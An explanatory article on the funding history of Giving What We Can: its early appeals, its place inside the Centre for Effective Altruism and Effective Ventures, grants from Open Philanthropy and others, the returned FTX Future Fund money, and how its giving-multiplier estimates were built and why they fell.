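# Who pays for Giving What We Can: Open Philanthropy, individual donors and the case made to them

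## From volunteers to the Centre for Effective Altruism's budget, 2009 to 2019

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is a British charity that asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities until they retire. The pledge is public but not legally binding, and GWWC now calls it the 10% Pledge. Toby Ord, an ethics researcher at Oxford, launched the group in 2009 with his wife Bernadette Young, then training as a doctor, and the philosopher William MacAskill. It started with 23 members and focused only on poverty in the developing world. It has since added animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes, and by 2026 it had more than 11,000 members. GWWC is part of effective altruism, a movement whose followers use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers.

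GWWC's *money moved* is the donations that reach other charities through it or because of it. A member's monthly gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, counts as money moved but never becomes GWWC's income. GWWC's *operating costs* are what it spends on its own staff, website, research and outreach, and it needs donations specifically to cover them. Members recorded $6.9 million of donations for 2015, according to *Fundraising for 2017* (2016), an appeal by GWWC's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. GWWC expected its operating costs in 2015 to be about £220,000.

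Some of the money that members gave away paid for the movement's own organisations. In a review of its progress, Giving What We Can (2016) reported that about 14% of the donations its members recorded went to its parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

### The first payroll

Volunteers ran GWWC for roughly its first three years. In 2011 MacAskill and others started a sister project, 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and the two groups then set up CEA as an umbrella body for both. The Charity Commission registered CEA on 20 November 2012 (*Governance EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*, the regulator's entry for CEA under its later name). GWWC already had paid staff by then. A colleague recalled two from mid-2012, three from mid-2013 and five by the spring of 2015, plus a changing group of interns.

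The early sums come mostly from answers that staff gave to donors in public discussions.

| Period | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–13 | £238,000 | Total costs |
| 2009–14 | £332,000 | Total costs |
| 2014 | About £120,000 | Cash spent |
| 2015 | About £220,000 | Expected spending |
| 2016 | £475,000 | Budget at the time of the winter appeal |

These working figures don't quite agree. The two running totals imply costs of £94,000 for 2014, about £26,000 less than that year's cash figure. Perhaps staff counted different things as costs for different purposes. The expected figure for 2015 looks about right, though. GWWC put its cost per new member at £270 for the second half of that year, when 371 people joined, which implies spending of about £100,000 in six months.

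In 2013 GWWC spent 80–85% of its money on salaries and support for interns, 10% on office rent, and the rest on materials. The planned jump to £475,000 in 2016 was also mainly for staff. GWWC had grown from three to six employees during 2015 and wanted eight or nine. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave its total budget for 2016 as about £1.2 million, so GWWC accounted for roughly two-fifths of it. That share is approximate because CEA's projects did not all treat shared costs and contingency money in the same way.

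### The two appeals of 2015

GWWC asked for this money in public twice in one year. In the spring, Giving What We Can (2015) set a target of £150,000, which would complete the year's budget and leave twelve months of reserves at year's end. A stretch target of £280,000 would add six more months of reserves and let staff go a year without another round of fundraising. To attract new donors, GWWC offered matching on gifts above £1,000 from anyone who had previously given it less than that, up to £5,000 per person and £50,000 in total. Staff said that if they fell short, they would not be able to keep Sam Deere, a recent recruit who handled the website and the press.

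One reader added up the budget lines in the prospectus and got £135,122, but the printed total was £203,420. GWWC's director, Michelle Hutchinson, had entered six months of costs for some lines and a full year for others. She apologised and posted corrections. In late June, with four days of the appeal left, GWWC still had to raise £34,000. Neither the winter appeal nor the progress review that followed it gives the final amount raised.

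By the winter, Giving What We Can had pledges for £193,000 of its £475,000 budget and needed another £282,000. Part of its case was an estimate that each dollar of cost produced about $104 in donations, up from $60 in the spring. The round brought in around £370,000, which appears to include the money already pledged, because GWWC compared it with the whole budget. The total was about £100,000 short of the full goal but above the £325,000 minimum GWWC had set for going ahead with its plans.

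Once the minimum was reached, two job offers and a new pay policy could go ahead. The policy set starting pay for a full-time employee at £21,000 a year, plus up to £3,000 for each year of relevant experience. One candidate declined the offer, and the budget fell to about £440,000.

GWWC depended on individual donors in these years, but small gifts did not make up most of its budget. GWWC described only the new donors in this round. Two gave more than £30,000 each, around ten gave about £2,000 each, and around twenty gave between £500 and £1,000 each. The thirty or so smaller donors together contributed £30,000 to £40,000, roughly a tenth of the round. The rest came from the two large new donors and from existing supporters, whose gifts GWWC did not break down. CEA, which counted more than 300 contributors across all its projects, added that a substantial part of GWWC's money came from people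 keen on development and giving but less interested in effective altruism.

### Whether a gift to GWWC reached GWWC

GWWC was not a separate legal entity from CEA, and its winter donation page, *Fundraising — Winter 2015* (2015), sent gifts through CEA. A reader of the spring appeal asked what guarantee donors had that CEA would not offset their gifts by giving GWWC less of its unrestricted money, which it could spend on any project. If CEA had planned to give GWWC £30,000 and a donor then gave GWWC the same amount, CEA could keep its own £30,000, and the donor would in effect have funded whatever CEA preferred to spend it on. CEA could get the same result by charging GWWC a larger share of rent and other common costs, or by borrowing its staff.

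CEA replied that the issue had not arisen before 2015. Until then it had committed unrestricted money in advance, either in fixed shares or in proportion to the restricted gifts each project attracted. Under the second rule, a gift to GWWC increased GWWC's share of the unrestricted money. From 2015, unrestricted money went into a Trustees' Discretionary Fund, which could rescue projects in an emergency, start experiments and make grants inside or outside CEA. CEA conceded that a gift to GWWC might make GWWC less likely to draw on this fund. It judged the effect small, since a GWWC short of cash would be more likely to employ one or two fewer people than to ask for a rescue. A donor who thought GWWC was CEA's only useful project, and who also expected its fundraising to go badly, had a reason to hold back.

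CEA expected GWWC's share of common costs to fall. GWWC had paid half of the central budget in early 2014, but newer projects had since started paying part of it.

The answer was candid but contained no guarantee. By early 2016 CEA had changed how it divided central costs, which cut GWWC's budget by around £50,000. The reader was therefore right that CEA could shift a sum worth a tenth of GWWC's budget by changing an allocation rule, but CEA was right about the direction, since the change favoured GWWC. Nothing in the published exchanges suggests that CEA used the rule to take money from GWWC.

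### The merger of 2016

Within months, GWWC no longer had its own budget. In July 2016 CEA merged four of its five teams under one management, leaving only 80,000 Hours autonomous. MacAskill (2016) explained in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* that teams had duplicated each other's work, notably in supporting local groups, and that joint decisions among their leaders were slow. One argument for separate organisations had been that a donor might care about only one of them, but he wrote that this no longer mattered much because CEA now had much better access to money.

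GWWC kept its name, pledge and website, but its team dispersed. Hutchinson left to help set up a research institute at Oxford. Three researchers moved to a project advising wealthy donors, which CEA closed in February 2017. GWWC replaced its own list of recommended charities with that of GiveWell, a larger American evaluator. The merged CEA also planned to put less weight on global poverty and on donating as such, the two things GWWC had been founded to promote. Donors who had funded GWWC's 2016 plan in December 2015 were supporting a rather different organisation by the following August.

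In its appeal for 2017, CEA described the pledge as "not a distinct project" and treated it as one way of measuring what several projects achieved. CEA spent £1.33 million in 2016 and sought at least £2.5 million for 2017, with no separate sum for GWWC. Some money was still earmarked for GWWC's work. Giving What We Can's *Our finances* refers readers to CEA's accounts for the year to June 2018 for these restricted funds, but gives no amount. Because the pledge was used to measure several projects, an outsider would have found it hard to tell what counted as spending on GWWC.

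CEA also absorbed the Giving What We Can Trust, a separate charity that passed gifts on to other organisations, and received its funds in November 2017. The Charity Commission's *Financial history GIVING WHAT WE CAN TRUST* lists £2.15 million of income in the Trust's accounts to June 2016. This was money to be passed on to other organisations and was not part of GWWC's budget.

From 2017 Julia Wise was mainly responsible for GWWC, and she became its president that June. She already had a full-time job at CEA, dealing with problems within the effective altruism community. Eight people had worked for GWWC in early 2016, but now it had part of one person's time and could call on a shared technical team. Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes* (2023) lists this thin staffing as an error and describes some of the results. The pledge form was broken for two weeks in 2017, and members waited more than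 a year for a new donation-tracking system to record recurring gifts.

Recruitment slowed as well. GWWC gained 945 pledges in the year to November 2016 and 495 in the year to November 2019. Thin staffing may explain part of this, but in its review of the year, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2017) attributed the slower growth to its deliberate decision to start presenting the pledge as a serious lifetime commitment and steering unsure people towards a temporary one. The thin staffing and the new approach coincided, so the pledge totals don't show how much each contributed.

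### Who paid for the parent

CEA paid whatever costs GWWC still had, so GWWC's funding came from CEA's donors, who at first were mostly individuals. Early in 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2017) reported that its winter drive had raised $2 million and that some donors were waiting to see whether Open Philanthropy would make a grant. Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

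In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave CEA $2.5 million for general support. GWWC was central to the argument for the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017) cites $1.4 billion of lifetime pledges and gives a low-end estimate that they would lead to $150 million of donations that would not otherwise have happened. CEA had spent less than $5 million in its whole history. Yet GWWC was not among the listed uses of the money, which were staff and salaries, local groups, conferences and grants to individuals. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) says that CEA expected to pass about half of the grant on to others. Very little of the money seems to have gone to the pledge.

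CEA also expected some of its larger individual donors to give less now that it needed them less, so that $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy would leave it only $1.5 million better off that year. CEA disclosed that Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, was one of its trustees.

Open Philanthropy then made three more grants: £2 million ($2,688,000) in June 2018, $2,756,250 in February 2019 and $1,755,921 in September 2019, the last partly for community-building grants. Together with the earlier grant, these total about $9.7 million. Open Philanthropy placed the 2018 grant within its work on building a community focused on global catastrophic risks, a very different focus from GWWC's original concern with poverty.

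In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to renew its support at a level below half of the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) budget, but by 2019 it provided about two-thirds of CEA's funding, according to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review*. Most of the rest came from a small number of major donors. The two grants Open Philanthropy made in 2019 are consistent with this. They equal 72% of the $6.24 million that CEA spent that year, although CEA may not have spent all of the grant money within the year.

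How much of that $6.24 million went on GWWC is unknown. CEA's budget table for 2019 has lines for general costs, local groups, two kinds of conference and a grants programme, but none for GWWC. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is fundraising for 2019* gives only core budgets of $4 million for 2018 and $5 million for 2019, and in it CEA told donors that it would divide their gifts among its projects as it saw fit. Separate figures exist for 80,000 Hours, which had the same legal parent throughout, because it stayed out of the merger. Its *Financial accounts* show spending for every year from 2012, rising from $60,000 to $2.39 million in 2019. Because GWWC received so little staff time, its cost between 2017 and 2019 was very probably well below the budget it had set for 2016, but any exact figure would be a guess.

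In 2019 CEA began planning to hire someone to run GWWC with more capacity than GWWC had had for several years. CEA thought this would probably mean making GWWC a separate organisation again.

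## Foundation grants and the rebuilding of the organisation, 2020 to 2024

CEA hired Luke Freeman to fill the post in 2020. Giving What We Can told its members that he would move it back towards running independently, while CEA continued to give it operational and financial support. GWWC had one full-time employee when the rebuilding began and ten by November 2023.

Freeman couldn't simply go back to the donors who had paid for the 2016 plan. Giving What We Can later described itself as "essentially on ice from 2017-2020", when most of its relationships with donors lapsed or moved elsewhere. Fundraising was also harder because people tended to assume that such a long-established, well-known group already had money. Its costs were rising too. In the year to June 2022, it took over EA Funds' donation platform, a website through which people can give to many different charities. EA Funds is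 a sister project that makes grants to small charitable projects.

The best figures for these years come from GWWC's legal parent, Effective Ventures, which first registered as CEA and later changed its name to distinguish itself from the project still called CEA. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) puts GWWC's income at £1,340,111 and its spending at £582,972, counting the British and American charities together. For the following year, the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) gives income of £2,118,715 and spending of £1,140,161 for the British charity alone. GWWC's spending therefore almost doubled in a year, even before adding whatever the American charity spent. These figures exclude money moved, which Effective Ventures kept in a separate fund.

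### The Future Fund's money

Two grants probably supplied most of Giving What We Can's income in the year to June 2022. Open Philanthropy gave $600,000 in November 2021, and the FTX Future Fund gave $700,000 in May 2022. Together they were worth about £1 million at the exchange rates of the time. That is three-quarters of the year's income, if Effective Ventures booked both in full before the end of June.

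The Future Fund used money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to pay for work meant to improve the long-run future. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a year later GWWC told a reader that it had returned the Future Fund's money. The repayment seems to have gone through Effective Ventures, which agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate £3,340,021 in exchange for a release from all possible claims. Effective Ventures did not break that sum down by project in its accounts, so GWWC's share is unclear. It is also unclear how much of the $700,000 had arrived before FTX collapsed.

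The grant was worth nearly as much as GWWC spent in the year to June 2022. Losing it might have stopped the hiring, but GWWC's income rose the next year, when Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant.

### Open Philanthropy's four grants

Between 2021 and 2024 Open Philanthropy made four grants to GWWC for general support, about $5.95 million in all.

| Date | Amount | Stated focus area |
|---|---|---|
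| November 2021 | $600,000 | Growing the community focused on reducing global catastrophic risks |
| February 2023 | $2,361,905 | Growing the effective altruism community |
| February 2024 | $785,000 | Growing the effective altruism community |
| November 2024 | $2,200,000 | Helping people use their careers and donations to help others |

The first two dates come from descriptions of later grants. Open Philanthropy described the $2.36 million grant as following its November 2021 support, and Open Philanthropy (2024) described the $785,000 grant as following its February 2023 support.

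The February 2023 grant was a little under £2 million. If all of it went to the British charity, it made up about 90% of GWWC's income there in the year to June 2023.

The money came from different parts of Open Philanthropy. Effective Giving and Careers, the programme that now funds GWWC, opened in July 2022, eight months after the $600,000 grant. Open Philanthropy placed that grant within its work on global catastrophic risks, so the two big grants of 2021–22 both came from longtermist funding, which gives great weight to the long-run future.

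The new programme very likely paid for the next two grants, though their label is vaguer. The programme was originally called Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing), which fits the label's wording about growing the effective altruism community. The evidence is firmer for the February 2024 grant. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz do much of their giving, keeps its own list of grants, and Good Ventures' *Giving What We Can* (2024) files this one under careers and donations. Open Philanthropy (2024) used the same label for the $2.2 million grant that November. The evidence for the February 2023 grant is a little weaker because it rests on the wording and timing.

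### Why a grantmaker pays fundraisers

Basnak and Snowden, who run Open Philanthropy's effective giving and careers programme, explain in *Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers Program* (2025) why Open Philanthropy pays fundraisers rather than giving the same money directly to a malaria charity. They argue that global health charities could use far more money cost-effectively than Open Philanthropy and other funders currently provide. A grant to a fundraiser that brings in other people's money can therefore do more for those charities than a direct grant of the same size, provided that the fundraiser's donors would not have given as effectively without it.

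The other attraction is that results are fairly easy to check. The programme counts what each fundraiser brings in, then makes deductions for money that went to less effective charities and money that donors would probably have given anyway. This reduces the $430 million that its grantees raised in 2023 and 2024 to about $160 million. Deductions this large make the result depend heavily on judgement, since nobody can observe what a donor would otherwise have done.

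Open Philanthropy gave the programme $10 million for its first twelve months and kept its annual budget at that level until a top-up for 2025. By March 2025 the programme had committed $28 million through 37 grants. About $20 million of this went to groups that raise money for effective charities, and the rest went to careers advice, new charities and research. Most of the fundraising grants supported work in mainland Europe, starting with the German group Effektiv Spenden. If the programme did pay for GWWC's last three grants, which total $5.35 million, GWWC received more than a quarter of the fundraising money.

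The programme generally caps its support at 50% of an established fundraising group's budget. Basnak and Snowden explain that such groups can find other income more easily than careers organisations can, from individual donors or by inviting people to add a tip when they give. They also acknowledge that the programme is the largest funder of most of its grantees, and that most would have to shrink or close without it. Renewals were likely to take about 65% of its future budget, leaving around $3.5 million a year for new grants, so a grantee that found other donors would free up money for other groups.

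It is hard to tell how the cap worked for GWWC in these years. The February 2024 grant equalled 37% of GWWC's basic budget for that year, but money left over from the previous grant may have helped to pay for 2024. The February 2023 grant was bigger than the basic budget for 2024. Either Open Philanthropy meant it to last more than a year, or the cap did not yet apply.

### The appeal of November 2023

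In November 2023 Giving What We Can (GWWC) asked the public to help pay its operating costs. *GWWC is funding constrained (and prefers broad-base support)* set out a baseline budget of $2.1 million for 2024 and a larger expansion budget. GWWC expected to start the year between $300,000 and $900,000 short of the baseline, depending on ongoing talks with funders. If it did not raise enough for the expansion budget, its plans for growth would suffer most, followed by research and work in new countries. Its case to donors rested mainly on an estimate that each dollar of operating costs had produced $30 for effective charities.

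A rough calculation supports the shortfall, even though GWWC's British fund held £1.5 million at the end of June. At the previous year's rate of spending, about £950,000 ($1.2 million) would have remained at the start of 2024. That would be a shortfall of about $900,000 against the baseline, at the top of GWWC's range. The calculation leaves out new gifts, money in the American charity and any charges from Effective Ventures, so it shows only that the range was plausible.

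GWWC blamed part of the shortage on its own rule against taking money from the evaluators and grantmakers whose recommendations it used, such as GiveWell and Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give. It had turned down offers because it thought donors might stop trusting its advice if the groups it relied on were also paying it. The rule mattered more once GWWC began "evaluating evaluators", a project to judge the quality of evaluators' work.

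One reader assumed that the refusal referred to Open Philanthropy's money. GWWC replied that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder, and that both organisations wanted Open Philanthropy's share of GWWC's funding to fall. The rest of that funding had come mostly from individuals and small foundations, apart from the money GWWC had returned to the Future Fund.

GWWC wanted many small recurring gifts, plus commitments of several years from larger donors. Donors using its platform could make a small gift by ticking a box to add 10% for GWWC. It said that if every donor did so, the additions could cover almost all its costs. The arithmetic is right, since GWWC expected to process more than $25 million in 2024, and a tenth of that is more than its baseline budget. But the box was optional, and GWWC was still asking for grants.

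Another reader suggested that Open Philanthropy commit three years ahead to a formula that tied its grant to how much support GWWC won from others. The formula would count the number of donors as well as the amount they gave, so that a few rich people could not decide the result. Open Philanthropy would lose some control over the size of its grant, but GWWC's budget was small enough that it could afford the difference. Small donors had no way of knowing whether their gifts would enlarge GWWC's budget or merely let Open Philanthropy give less, which was a real weakness of the appeal, and a published formula would have let them find out.

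### A match from Meta Charity Funders

In December GWWC added a matching offer. Each dollar donated towards its operating costs between 1 December 2023 and 31 January 2024 would bring it another, up to $200,000 in matching funds. The match covered only the first $50,000 from each donor and excluded anyone who had given more than $250,000 since the start of 2022 (Giving What We Can, 2023). A full match would bring in $400,000 including the donations themselves, which GWWC thought would nearly fill the gap in its baseline budget. By then it evidently expected a gap near the bottom of its range.

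The matching money came from Meta Charity Funders, a circle of wealthy donors that had launched that July. Its members review applications together, but each decides alone what to fund. Meta Charity Funders reported receiving 101 applications in its first round and making six awards worth $686,580. GWWC received the largest, though it had asked for $1.5 million. The members liked its past record and expected its future returns to be only slightly lower. They chose a match partly to help GWWC find a wider range of donors, and partly so they could make a fairly large grant while paying for less of the 2024 budget than they otherwise would. The circle did not want groups to depend on it for long because it could not predict who its members would be.

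Readers asked what would happen to the $200,000 if nobody else gave. Presumably the members would give it to something they thought was about as good. GWWC answered that it would receive only as much of the money as it raised from others, but that the funders had not told it what they would do with the rest. It then reworded the announcement. One reader still thought that donors should more or less ignore the match when deciding how much to give, because their priorities were probably close to those of the people offering it. That seems right for a donor who cares about effective charities in general, but for one who specifically wanted GWWC to have more money, the match did double the gift, as long as the $200,000 had not run out.

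### Leaving Effective Ventures

Giving What We Can announced in December 2023 that it would leave Effective Ventures. The month before, Effective Ventures' trustees had decided to turn all their projects into independent organisations and eventually close Effective Ventures itself, but Giving What We Can presented the move as its own choice, and it had considered leaving for some time. It wanted governance that fitted its mission more closely, more control over its operating costs, and the ability to manage its own legal and reputational risks. Effective Ventures housed more than ten projects, and after FTX's collapse the Charity Commission had opened an inquiry into the charity as a whole. The Commission ended the inquiry in May 2024 and found that the trustees had acted properly.

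The move took most of a year. GWWC set up new charities in the United States and Britain, with one in Canada to follow, and recruited boards for them. It also had to transfer its contracts, databases and donation platform. Giving What We Can (2024) declared the separation complete on 31 August 2024 and reported that it could already process bank transfers and gifts of shares and cryptocurrency faster than before.

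The larger financial change was that GWWC chose and paid for its own services after the separation. Effective Ventures had charged its projects for central services according to how much they used. According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), it deducted these charges from a project's income and did not list them as spending. GWWC's published spending under Effective Ventures therefore probably understates its full cost. The charges may also help to explain why GWWC's British fund had an income of minus £822,337 in the year to June 2024. Charges alone can hardly account for that amount, because it exceeds the £601,678 the fund spent directly that year. Effective Ventures may also have moved money to GWWC's new charities.

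Independence also settled the 2015 question of whether a parent charity might offset gifts to GWWC by cutting its own support, because GWWC was now a separate charity with no sister projects. By then the parent, Effective Ventures, was giving GWWC little support that it could have cut. In the year to June 2023 it moved £11.6 million from its general funds into funds for particular projects, and none of that money went to GWWC's operating costs.

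Leaving its parent charity also ended two awkward connections for GWWC. It had refused money from evaluators whose advice it used, yet it belonged to the same legal charity as EA Funds, whose grantmaking funds it helped raise money for. Its parent's board had also included staff of its largest funder, Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel was a trustee until March 2024, and Eli Rose joined that February. Effective Ventures disclosed that both had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's grants to its projects.

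In November 2024, Open Philanthropy gave GWWC $2.2 million, its first grant to GWWC as an independent organisation. By June 2025, Effective Ventures held only £11,989 for GWWC's operating costs.

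## The multiplier estimates used to ask for money

The $30 per dollar that GWWC cited in its 2023 appeal was its *giving multiplier*, the donations it estimates it caused divided by what it spent. GWWC acknowledges in *Our impact* that if the multiplier fell below 1x, its funders would do more good by giving to the charities directly.

The published figures have varied enormously.

| Published | Period covered | Best guess |
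|---|---|---|
| Spring 2015 | 2009–13 | 6 to 1 already given, 60 to 1 expected |
| Winter 2015 | 2009–14 | About 104 to 1 expected |
| 2023 | 2020–22 | 30x |
| June 2025 | 2023–24 | 6x |
| June 2026 | 2025 | 7x |

The current figure of 7x comes from Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, which puts the donations GWWC caused that year at $16 million and its costs at $2.3 million.

### From a pledge to a multiplier

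Aidan Whitfield of GWWC's research team sets out the full calculation in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (2025). It starts with one new 10% pledger. Recent pledgers who recorded any gifts averaged $8,491 a year, but only about 59% record a gift in their first year, and that share drops quickly before levelling off near 28%. The model gives the share recording a gift after *t* years as 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*. The average pledger therefore records the equivalent of only ten years' giving over the 35 years between pledging at about 30 and retiring at 65. Whitfield then makes four adjustments.

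| Step | Value per pledge |
|---|---|
| Gifts recorded over 35 years | $88,199 |
| Discount future gifts by 3.5% a year | $53,445 |
| Add gifts that pledgers made but did not record (× 1.14) | $60,960 |
| Keep only gifts to effective charities (77%) | $47,192 |
| Keep only gifts that GWWC caused (33%) | $15,446 |

The discount reflects the view that charities gain from having money sooner. The last step reduces the estimate most and has the weakest evidence. GWWC asked pledgers what they would have given if they had never come across it, then assumed that it had half as much influence on people who did not answer the survey. Whitfield concedes that GWWC had no strong reason for choosing a half.

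GWWC gained a net 1,347 pledges in the two years, worth $20.8 million by this estimate. Trial Pledges, which commit people to give for a limited time, added $0.8 million. This *lifetime* method credits GWWC with the money on the day someone signs, although some of it will not arrive until the 2050s.

A second, *realised* method counts only what pledgers gave in 2023 and 2024, regardless of when they signed. They recorded $66.7 million, excluding gifts from four people who averaged more than $1 million a year and whom GWWC seemed not to have influenced. The same adjustments for unrecorded gifts, effectiveness and influence reduce this to $19.3 million.

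GWWC averages the two results. Adding them would count a pledge once at signing and again each time the pledger gave. The weights made little difference in 2023–24 but mattered a great deal in the previous evaluation. Pledgers gave $26 million because of GWWC in 2020–22, while the new pledges of those years were worth an estimated $83 million (*GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)*). GWWC gave the realised method two-thirds of the weight then and gives it half now.

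For 2023–24 the average is $20.4 million. People who gave through GWWC's platform without pledging add $7.0 million. GWWC then subtracts $3.9 million for the good its staff might have done elsewhere, assuming they would have earned twice as much and given half of it away. Because GWWC treats all its costs as pay, this deduction equals its total spending and lowers the multiplier by one. That leaves $23.5 million, which GWWC divides by its costs of $3.9 million to get 6.0.

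### The ratios of 2015

The 2015 estimates, which GWWC called leverage ratios, depended far more on future donations. By the end of 2013, members had pledged $146 million. 80,000 Hours reported that this fell to $26 million, or about $60 for each dollar spent, after adjusting for dropouts, gifts members would have made anyway and the delay before they gave. Only about $6 per dollar spent had already reached charities, so roughly nine-tenths of the $60 was money members had yet to give.

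The ratio rose to 104 that winter because GWWC had added the results for 2014, when its membership doubled and its cumulative costs grew by only 40%. In a copy of the spreadsheet, GWWC assumed that 4.8% of members would leave or stop giving each year and that 51% of donations were new money. GWWC's *Giving Review 2014* supports the 51% figure. It estimated that $1.24 million of $2.44 million in donations was new money, though that estimate also came from members' own answers.

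Two other choices raised the multiplier. GWWC credited itself with $13.1 million of the $43.4 million total for steering gifts that members would have made anyway towards better charities. It also assumed that keeping members would cost $1,200 a year for forty years. By 2025 GWWC was attributing a third of each pledge's value to later work to keep pledgers giving, which suggests that $1,200 was far too low. The spreadsheet copy gives 77 to 1 but uses the same $344 million of pledges as the winter estimate, so at least one other input must have changed.

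A reader of the spring appeal objected that GWWC had spread each member's gifts evenly over a career. People usually earn more as they get older, so more of the money would come late, when more members would have dropped out and the discount would be larger. GWWC reran the numbers with donations rising from $1.7 million in the first year to $5.6 million in the fortieth, and the ratio fell from 60 to 44. GWWC replied that the lifetime total was probably too low, since it relied on members' cautious guesses about future pay, and on median wages for members who hadn't guessed. The reader accepted this. With the winter figures, the same calculation gave 69 to 1 if income growth only delayed the gifts, and 157 to 1 if it also increased them.

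GWWC warned donors against reading much into the ratio. Its staff described it as a sanity check and guessed that it would settle between 20 and 60 as the payroll grew (Giving What We Can).

### Why 30x became 6x

The 2020–22 estimate fell inside that range, and the next one fell far below it. The first estimate, $62 million of value at 30x, implies that GWWC spent about $2.1 million over three years, or $0.7 million a year. The second, $24 million at 6x, implies about $4 million over two years, or $2 million a year. Annual spending therefore nearly tripled, while annual value fell from about $21 million to $12 million. Whitfield estimates that annual costs rose about two and a half times after adjusting for inflation.

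With costs held at their earlier level, the 2023–24 multiplier would have been 17x. The rest of the fall, from 30x to 17x, was partly a real decline in results, as new 10% Pledges dropped from about 1,200 a year to 700, and partly due to changes in GWWC's methods. GWWC cut its estimate of a pledge's value from $24,000 to $15,000, mainly because it now expected average giving to decline over time. It also stopped counting gifts from non-pledgers who gave more than $140,000 in a year, after its largest donors reported that GWWC had little effect on how much they gave. That rule excluded $20 million of donations from the count, although the total given by non-pledgers had hardly changed.

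Applying the newer methods to the earlier period roughly separates these causes. At the lower value per pledge, 1,200 pledges are worth $18.5 million a year. Averaging that with the $9.3 million of realised giving, adding $3.5 million from non-pledgers and making the usual deduction for staff gives a multiplier of about 22x. By this estimate, the change of method lowered the multiplier from 30x to 22x, the shortage of pledges lowered it to 17x, and higher spending, by far the largest factor, lowered it to 6x. GWWC has since also attributed the decline largely to costs that grew faster than pledges.

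GWWC attributed part of the extra cost to its separation from Effective Ventures. That can't be the lasting reason, because it spent more in 2025, after the separation, than in either of the two years before. The larger team and the deliberate push for growth matter more. GWWC blamed the shortage of pledges partly on slower growth in effective altruism and partly on not making pledges its priority until 2024.

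GWWC also published a pessimistic estimate of 0.9x for 2023–24, compared with 9x for 2020–22. It counts only gifts to charities that GWWC itself recommended, and assumes less influence on donors and a higher discount rate. The estimate falls below 1x only because it also assumes that GWWC's staff could have earned four times their pay and given half of it away. With the ordinary assumption about pay, it would be about 1.9x, and outside reviewers had told GWWC that even that assumption was too harsh. GWWC probably did raise more than it cost, but by a much smaller margin than before.

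The multiplier recovered modestly to 7x in 2025. New 10% Pledges grew by 24% and Trial Pledges by 43%, and annual value rose by about a third while spending rose by about a sixth. GWWC revised its model of pledges again in the same evaluation, so the one-point gain may not all come from better results.

### Members who stop reporting

Nearly every input depends on what members choose to tell GWWC. In 2015 it calculated how fully members kept their pledges, using the 137 of its 268 earliest members who had supplied enough information. These members gave 17% more than they had promised. GWWC argued that the others were probably similar, because it knew many people who gave but would not log their donations.

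The 2020–22 evaluation went further and reported that average recorded giving rose over time, because those who continued increased their giving enough to make up for those who stopped. One reader worried that people who drift away are also the hardest to survey. He charted the reporting rates and disputed Giving What We Can's impression that they levelled off at around 30%, because the rates for recent groups were still falling as they approached that level. GWWC agreed that there was no clear plateau.

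The next evaluation reversed the finding about rising gifts. GWWC also followed up with pledgers who had recorded nothing and found little sign that most of them were giving, though the sample was very small. If 4.8% of members dropped out each year, as GWWC assumed in 2015, 78% would still be giving after five years, but only about 30% are recording gifts by then. Some of the others surely give without recording it, but the optimistic 2015 assumption now looks hard to defend. The 2025 evaluation found that people drop out faster still but that those who stay give more over time, and the estimate of $15,000 per pledge barely changed.

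The multiplier depends heavily on how one extends about ten years of data over a whole career. Vasco Grilo, who had earlier advised GWWC on its methods, recalculated the 2023–24 figure in *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* (Grilo, 2025) by fitting a separate trend to the pledgers who joined each year. His three versions gave 8.3x, 8.4x and 9.2x, compared with 6.3x from GWWC's own lifetime method. In the simplest version, average giving falls by about 4% a year. But he gave more weight to groups with larger donations and longer records, which favours early members. Giving by people who joined between 2019 and 2022 fell by 11% to 29% a year, and if new pledgers resemble these later members, his estimates are too high. However, the later groups have mostly been observed in their first few years, when dropout is fastest, so their steep declines may not last.

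Better records would still leave doubt about how much GWWC influenced donations. Pledgers who gave around $120,000 a year credited GWWC with 41% of their donations, while those who gave under $10,000 mostly credited it with more than half. For the largest donors whom GWWC surveyed separately and kept in the estimate, the figure was 14%. Less than 1% of donors gave half the money recorded in 2020–22, so the multiplier depends heavily on what a few dozen people say they would have given without GWWC. By 2025, several pledgers giving over $1 million reported that GWWC had affected how much they gave, whereas the previous survey had found no evidence of this.

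### The return on the next dollar

All of GWWC's headline figures are averages over past spending, but someone deciding whether to give needs the *marginal* multiplier, the return on the next dollar. In 2015 several readers suspected that the two differed greatly. They argued that volunteers had created the pledge and the website before GWWC had paid staff, so the ratio credited paid staff with results that had cost almost nothing. GWWC had also added about 100 members in each of 2011 and 2012, and such steady growth made it hard to tell what extra staff achieved.

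GWWC answered that new members often came through press coverage, student groups and personal conversations, which staff could expand. A pledge event in Cambridge had brought in around 80 people who would not otherwise have joined, and one employee had recruited nine by writing to conference attendees. GWWC estimated that its marginal return was even higher than its average return. One defender added that, starting from 60 to 1, the return on new work would fall below 1 to 1 only if that work had about a 98% chance of achieving nothing. This was a reasonable argument for funding GWWC but a poor one for expecting a return anywhere near 60 to 1.

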